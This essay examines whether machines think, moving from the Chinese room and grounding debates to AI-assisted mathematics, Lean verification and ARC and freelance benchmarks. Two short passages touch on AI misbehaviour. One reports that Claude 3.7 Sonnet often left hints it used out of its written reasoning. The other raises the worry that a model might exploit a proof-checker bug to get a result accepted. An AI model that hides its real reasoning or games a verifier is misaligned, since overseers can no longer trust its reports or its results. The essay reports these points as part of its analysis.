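Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters back. Unknown to him, the strings are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

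1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Searle considered the brain a machine and thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. But he denied that a program could be enough for thought by itself, whatever runs it. His argument applies to neural networks as well as to symbolic programs, since a person could also work through a network's multiplications by hand.

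According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do everything in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger".

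This answer assumes that nothing inside Searle could understand Chinese unless he did. John McCarthy rejected this assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He argued that the process in the man's head might understand Chinese, if it met certain other conditions, even though the man does not. The philosopher David Cole later imagined people outside the room asking "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers would not describe Searle. If he also ran a program for Korean, the Korean answers might express quite different memories and include a claim to know no Chinese.

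So the second premise can be true of Searle even if the program creates understanding that is not his. This does not show that there is any understanding in the room. As Searle complained, the main reason to think there is understanding is that the answers are good, and he had questioned whether that is enough.

The size of the task also makes our intuitions hard to trust. Llama3-70B has 70 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a token. A man doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 2,200 years for each token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Slowness may not prevent understanding, but it makes the man's impressions a poor guide to what the whole process achieves.

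In the robot reply, Searle's critics accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose giving it a camera, arms and wheels so that its symbol for hamburgers would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle imagined himself in the computer's place and replied that the camera would only send him more symbols. He could steer the robot across a kitchen without knowing that there was a robot or a kitchen. Fodor agreed that a program alone is not enough for beliefs, but objected that Searle had ruled out only one kind of link between symbols and the world, the kind that passes through a person inside the robot, and that other kinds might work. This seems right, because whether a symbol refers to hamburgers could depend on facts that the person inside cannot observe. Neurons in the visual cortex have no access to hamburgers either, since they receive only signals from other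 cells.

Searle later argued more generally that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone can never produce content. Chalmers parodied this argument in 1996 by pointing out that recipes are purely formal too. Form alone is not enough to make something crumbly, but it doesn't follow that nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Similarly, a program does nothing until it runs on a computer, which is a physical system with causes and effects. It is harder to say which causes and effects give an inner state its meaning.

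### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a string of characters, finds only more strings, and never learns what any of them mean. Harnad thought that symbolic programs were in the same position, and that their symbols had meaning only for the people who used the programs.

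Harnad was asking a narrower question than Searle. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he wanted to know how symbols could have meaning of their own, whether or not the system understands them, and he thought the problem could be solved. A dictionary is useful to someone who already knows some of the words. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the definition "striped horse". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and asks how many a reader must already know to learn the rest from their definitions.

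Harnad proposed grounding those first words in two kinds of sensory representation. One preserves the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic system to combine their names, so his solution drew on both accounts of thinking. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects symbols only to other inner states, such as a stored image of a horse, which also needs something to make it about horses.

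### What could make a state about latitude?

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what gives a state its content, and it helps to apply them all to the same example. Researchers can read the approximate coordinates of cities from a language model's activations. Suppose they find a direction in those activations along which the value is 49 for Paris, 41 for New York and 38 for Rome. The first two are correct latitudes in degrees, but Rome is at 42, slightly north of New York. Does this direction represent latitude, and if so, is 38 a mistake?

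A purely causal theory has the same trouble here as with the white wall under a red lamp. The direction carries information about latitude, through a chain from cities to writers to training text, but also about climate and how people write. If the reading for Rome is 38 because so many texts mention its warm weather, it accurately reflects how people describe Rome, and the theory gives us no reason to call it a mistake about latitude.

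Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske solved this problem by appealing to a state's history. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking something even when it fails to do so. Dretske emphasised learning, in which a state comes to control behaviour *because* it carries certain information. Millikan emphasised the processes that use the state. For her, the state's content is the condition that must hold for those processes to succeed in the way they did in the past.

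Whether a reading of 38 for Rome is a mistake depends on what training selected the direction for. If most writers believed that Rome was south of New York, 38 would predict their sentences better than 42 would. So while the model is only learning to predict text, the direction's function is arguably to match what people write, and 38 is no mistake. Later training usually rewards accurate answers. If the direction survived that stage because it helped the model answer questions about cities correctly, its function concerns the cities themselves, and 38 is a mistake. Nobody can read this history from the finished network. The theory also has the odd consequence that if an identical network came together by chance, its direction would represent nothing.

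In inferential role theories, a state's meaning depends on how the system reasons with it, not on its history. By this standard, the direction probably means latitude if the model uses it to draw enough of the conclusions people draw from latitude, for instance that Paris is north of Rome and has longer days in June. But the same problem arises here as with the four strings of S and K, which could stand equally well for the seasons or the points of the compass. A model of an invented planet with cities in the same arrangement would reason in exactly the same way, so something else has to make this model's states about Earth. Inferential role theories are more convincing for words such as "and", which don't refer to anything in the world.

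A structural theory compares patterns. The readings for hundreds of cities might match the cities' real arrangement well, except for Rome's, and that would be a good reason to call its reading of 38 a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe similar findings for colours. In one study, GPT-3 saw a few examples and could then give roughly the right mixture of red, green and blue for other colour names. However, matches are easy to find. The readings 49, 41 and 38 might also match the ages of three cousins, and nobody thinks the direction is about them.

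Nicholas Shea combined several of these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, a state's content depends on a relation to the world, such as a correlation or a structural match, that the system exploits to perform one of its functions. Those functions can come from learning as well as from evolution. To apply this to the model, researchers could change Rome's reading from 38 to 55 and check whether the model then places Rome north of Paris. They would also need evidence that training had selected the model for getting geography right. If both conditions hold, the direction represents latitude and the reading of 38 is wrong. The cousins are irrelevant because their ages don't explain any of the model's successes. Shea's account seems the most useful for machines, since researchers can test whether a network exploits a relation and can examine how developers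 trained it.

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories of content explain what a state represents in a system that already represents things, but not how any physical system came to represent things. Wu thinks that language models have not clearly made this transition. Their states encode statistical patterns in data, but this does not show that the models use those states in a way that is sensitive to what the states are about. If Wu is right, we also lack an explanation of how brains came to represent things, so the lack of one for machines is no special reason to deny that they have representations.

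### Do language models refer to anything?

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and writes the replies itself, although it has never encountered a coconut or a tree. Its messages seem to have no meaning apart from what the castaways read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a similar worry about language models the vector grounding problem, because the models compute with vectors instead of symbols.

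In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that language models can refer to things if their states carry information about the world and training has given those states the function of carrying it. These two conditions resemble Shea's. The information can come indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned the word from others, and text connects a language model to uranium in a similar way. Training for accuracy can satisfy the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that training to predict text may be enough in limited domains such as board games, where a model predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

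Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a machine doesn't need senses or a body to refer, and that having them would not be enough. In one of their thought experiments, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link "football" to sights, sounds and kicks, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They see more promise in recent robot models whose training connects what the robots perceive and do with whether they succeed.

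Chalmers similarly argued in 2023 that a being without senses could still think, for example about mathematics, so a lack of senses does not prove that language models cannot think. Such a being might understand prime numbers without knowing what a hamburger tastes like. The argument does not show that language models do think.

Several recent papers reject the case for reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that theories based on selection were designed for animals, which feed or flee successfully because their inner states track the world. Language models are selected for using language well, and their connection to the world comes from human raters. If the raters wrongly believed that Rome was south of New York, they would reward the model for saying so. The objection has less force when a physical outcome determines the reward, as when a robot drops a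 cup. But Cojocariu also holds that only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them, which would exclude every present machine regardless of its training.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models learn patterns in language about the world rather than in the world itself. On this view, human readers link the words to the world when they take "Paris is the capital of France" to be about Paris. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, a 2024 paper by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, offers a reply, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learned from. Both sides agree that the link depends on other people. Most of us also depend on other people when we talk about uranium, so sceptics need to explain why the same kind of link fails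 for machines. Their best answer is probably that people have direct contact with many other things, while a model trained only on text depends on others for everything.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand other minds or perform speech acts, such as making a promise, because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. That premise is now hard to defend. Models that work as agents routinely change a program, run it and use the result to decide what to change next, which is a basic way to learn about causes.

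Researchers have disagreed about this for some time. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### From content to belief

Even if the direction represents latitude, it is not a belief. Beliefs, doubts and desires are propositional attitudes, which means they are attitudes towards a complete claim, such as "Rome is north of New York". Gottlieb and colleagues explain that Chalmers distinguishes between finding the concepts an AI system uses and finding its propositional attitudes. He calls the second project propositional interpretability. If researchers found that a model's features for Rome, New York and "north of" were all active, they would still not know whether the model believes the claim, doubts it, or is writing a story in which it is true.

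Chalmers (2025) proposed "thought logging" as a goal for researchers, meaning a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers probable. This goal remains distant because probes and sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than to recording these attitudes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers dispositions to act as well as inner representations. If a model believes that Rome is north of New York, that belief should affect how it answers a quiz, plans a flight and estimates the length of a winter day. A state that affected only the quiz answer would be a poor candidate for a belief.

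### Understanding and experience

Having states with content does not guarantee understanding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the point of grounding is if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding is a necessary part of understanding. To understand latitude, a machine needs states that are about latitude, but it also has to be able to explain the idea, apply it to new cases and notice when a claim conflicts with it. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and experimenters can test for it.

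Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether its states have meaning. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Searle increasingly linked the two questions, and in 2010 he described the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as meaning. But suppose someone hears "What is 5 plus 7?" and answers "12", while having the inner experience of hearing "What is 10 plus 14?" We would probably still credit this person with understanding the question, so understanding may not depend on the feeling of understanding.

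Functionalists think that the right organisation would be enough for a machine to have experiences, because they define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. Some support this by imagining surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one by one with chips that send the same signals. The patient would keep behaving normally and describing the same feelings, so it is hard to see at what point experience would disappear.

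Defenders of biological views, such as Searle, reply that experience depends on the physical and chemical powers of living brains. A computer can simulate photosynthesis without producing sugar, and they think a simulated brain would likewise produce no experience. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons of someone in pain, and doubted that the population as a whole would feel anything. Both sides rely on intuitions about cases that nobody has observed.

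Neither view would settle whether a machine can think in general. If functionalists are right, we would still need to find out whether a particular machine has the right organisation, and even a conscious machine might plan no better than a mouse. If the biological view is right, a computer without experiences might still form representations of the world, draw conclusions from them and learn new subjects. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models make inferences, but they assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious.

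## Do the most capable machines today think in symbols?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models that constantly use explicit symbols. They write out their reasoning in words and formulas, run programs, and submit proofs to software that checks every step. But a thinker can use symbols without thinking in them, as a shopper does with a calculator. To tell whether these systems think in symbols, we need to know how much of their reasoning happens inside the network. Mathematics is the best place to look, because it has very hard problems whose solutions a patient reader can check.

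### What the network does and what it delegates

When given 47 and 38 to add, a language model trained to reason in writing might produce "7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1" before "85". Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text serves as a working memory, like that of the production system that did the same sum with six rules. But the production system could only apply its rules, while the language model's network both selects and performs each step, and nothing forces it to carry the 1.

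The written steps may also leave out part of the reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written steps only about a quarter of the time.

If the model writes a program instead, the network specifies the calculation and an ordinary interpreter performs it. The interpreter always carries the 1, but if the network wrote 74 instead of 47, the interpreter will add the wrong numbers.

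Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the kernel must approve every Lean proof. Like the procedure that applied modus ponens to sentences about a cat and a dog, the kernel checks each step by comparing marks. It does not look for proofs, although other parts of Lean can fill in routine steps.

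| Use of symbols | What the network does | What the external system does |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Chooses each step and carries it out | Stores the text |
| Code | Decides what to calculate and writes the program | Runs the program exactly |
| Proof checker | Finds the ideas, writes the proof and repairs rejected steps | Accepts or rejects each step |

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers. A careless statement that involves subtraction might therefore be easy to prove and have little to do with the original problem. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement.

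### Two ways to do Olympiad problems

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a system on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It solved four of them, a silver-medal score, but took up to three days on some. Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, describes how it worked. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system then searched through a tree of possible proof steps in Lean, and a language model suggested which branches to try. (A separate program handled geometry.)

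DeepMind's 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, enough for gold, and a language model from OpenAI did equally well. Lampinen concludes that the systems became better and more general when their designers stopped requiring every step to be formally valid. This is plausible, since having to justify each step before taking the next makes it hard to try a rough idea and fix the details later.

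But the two systems are hard to compare, because they faced different problems and the 2025 system had a much stronger language model. A system from the startup Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems, and it wrote its proofs in Lean. Later that year AxiomProver, which also writes its proofs in Lean, solved eight of the twelve problems in the Putnam competition for university students, according to the timeline on Lean's website. So writing in Lean does not prevent a strong network from doing well.

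Networks now also do the translation that people did by hand in 2024. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The result has about 100,000 lines of code for each page of the original, presumably because the proof relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics.

### A counterexample short enough for a social media post

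On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. It had been open for almost 90 years. His post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, gives a rule that turns any three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones:

- First: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- Second: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
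- Third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

If we treat the three numbers as a point in space, the rule usually moves that point somewhere else. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around a point, and is negative if the rule also produces a mirror image. For this rule, the determinant is −2 everywhere. The conjecture implied that any rule of this kind with a constant, nonzero determinant can be reversed, so no two points end up in the same place.

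But (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both go to (0, 2, 0). For the first point, *xy* is −1, so 1 + *xy* is zero and the first formula gives 0. The second gives −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and the third gives 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The other point is easier to check because *x* is zero. No rule can reverse the formulas, since it would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to two different points.

We know less about how Alpöge and Claude found the formulas. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the formulas. Fable is a general-purpose model. Lampinen thinks it probably wrote equations along the way, and perhaps programs, but the full details are not public. The mathematician Terence Tao judged the example "highly unlikely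 to be located by brute force". If he is right, something narrowed the search, probably the network.

Ramos and colleagues confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, another proof checker. That was useful, but mathematicians could have managed without it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians needed a proof checker for Alpöge's next announcement. On 20 November 2026, he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

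*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge described the discovery. Alpöge had been looking at a simplified problem in which two very different ideas worked well together. He guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, and from then on Claude increasingly took the lead. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

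Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contributions. An older proof of a related theorem depends on multiplicity, the number of times a solution repeats. For example, the equation (*x* − 3)² = 0 has the solution 3 twice. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were considering whether a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, could replace it. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge wrote that Claude made tens of contributions as striking as this one.

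So an expert chose the direction, and the network produced many of the decisive ideas. AI does not always need this much guidance. Torres summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The external system's role is much better documented. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after a day, on four grounds:

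1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the final theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

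Only the first of these required people to judge what the symbols meant. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate modules of code. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about one in 40 million. Anyone writing a proof this long, human or machine, would need a checker that almost never errs.

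Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner has not seen one do this without being told to. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

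Lean now influences when mathematicians announce results. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster made three results public in September but held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because Lean had not finished checking it. But a checker like Lean does not explain anything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

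### Games without instructions

The ARC puzzles test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. The first two sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use coloured grids. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. When the third set appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026:

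| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

All four are language models, not program-search systems like those researchers once built for the grid puzzles. The last row shows that a model can excel at the grids and still fail at almost all of the games.

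ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an earlier OpenAI model released in September, invented a compact notation for each game it played. In a game with extending parts, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. It also recorded the positions of objects and the rules it had worked out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which led in July with 30.2%, had already translated games into algebra, according to The Decoder.

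Astra's score depended heavily on what it could keep from one move to the next. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored at most 62.7%. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning and condense long conversations, it scored up to 99.9%. With both additions, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so memory mattered far more than long deliberation in these games. Nobody outside OpenAI can see the hidden reasoning, but it may be ordinary text, in which case the improvement came from having more written symbols rather than from doing without them.

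Under the second arrangement, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included one to find a path, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs form a world model in explicit symbols, which the network built during the game.

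### Paid work

ARC Prize does not consider Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of generality. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

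Astra can therefore win nearly every ARC game and still fall short on about four out of five freelance projects. One likely reason is that no program can check whether an animation is what the client wanted. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, so AI models are also improving at work that a program can't check.

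### Is the intelligence in the network?

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising path to AI that both recognises patterns and reasons robustly. They argue that scaling up networks is not enough, and point to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models. If they are right, networks alone should keep failing at exact reasoning, and a symbolic component should help most where every step has to be correct.

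Lampinen thinks symbol systems are tools and the intelligence lies in the network that uses them. On this view, people are good at spotting patterns but not naturally good at logic. They write symbols down to replace a hard inference with a series of easy ones, and with practice they learn to do some of this in their heads, imperfectly. Lampinen taught people some group theory, which covers systems like the arithmetic of a clock face, then tested whether they could infer the general rules. They did little better than chance. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes, which would be surprising if human reasoning ran on an infallible inner logic. If language models work similarly, they should improve when designers remove built-in symbolic constraints, and they should choose promising ideas by something like intuition.

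An AI system's use of Lean or Python is informative only when we can tell what the symbolic part contributed. Tool use alone doesn't support Belle and Marcus. They call their field a "broad church", and if it includes any network that can run a program, then it includes practically every AI agent of 2026 and their prediction could hardly fail. Mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes from this that part of their mind is a proof checker. Tool use alone doesn't support Lampinen either, since a network might depend on its tools for most of what it achieves.

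The discoveries in mathematics fit Lampinen's view better. A proof checker can reject a bad chain of theta lifts, but it can't find the right length, √*X*. Engineers built the symbolic search in the 2024 Olympiad system, and the network guided it. The general-purpose models that found new mathematics in 2026 had no such structure built in.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the ARC games without running any code, which is evidence against the need for a separate symbolic engine, at least for problems of that size. Belle and Marcus published their paper in March 2026, before these results, and their doubts about how reliably networks handle rules now look too strong. But Astra wrote down its rules and plans, and we can't tell from the scores how well it would have played if it could not write anything.

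Belle and Marcus have a stronger case when it comes to very long proofs and trust. Without Lean, few mathematicians would have accepted the Riemann proof, however good the network's ideas were. Lampinen considers verification irrelevant to what intelligence is. That seems right if the question is where ideas come from, but it is less convincing if the question is what the whole system can do, because ideas that build on one another across 175,187 modules are worth little if an early one is wrong.

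Even if the intelligence is all in the network, the network might still think in symbols. Researchers have found something like variables inside Llama 3, and separate codes for roles and fillers inside GPT-OSS. Lampinen could welcome these findings, because the codes are imperfect and nobody designed them, as we would expect if a network had partly absorbed the symbol systems in its training data. A defender of the language of thought could welcome them too. But the findings come from older models working on short, artificial problems, and they don't show what was happening inside Claude when it proposed √*X*.
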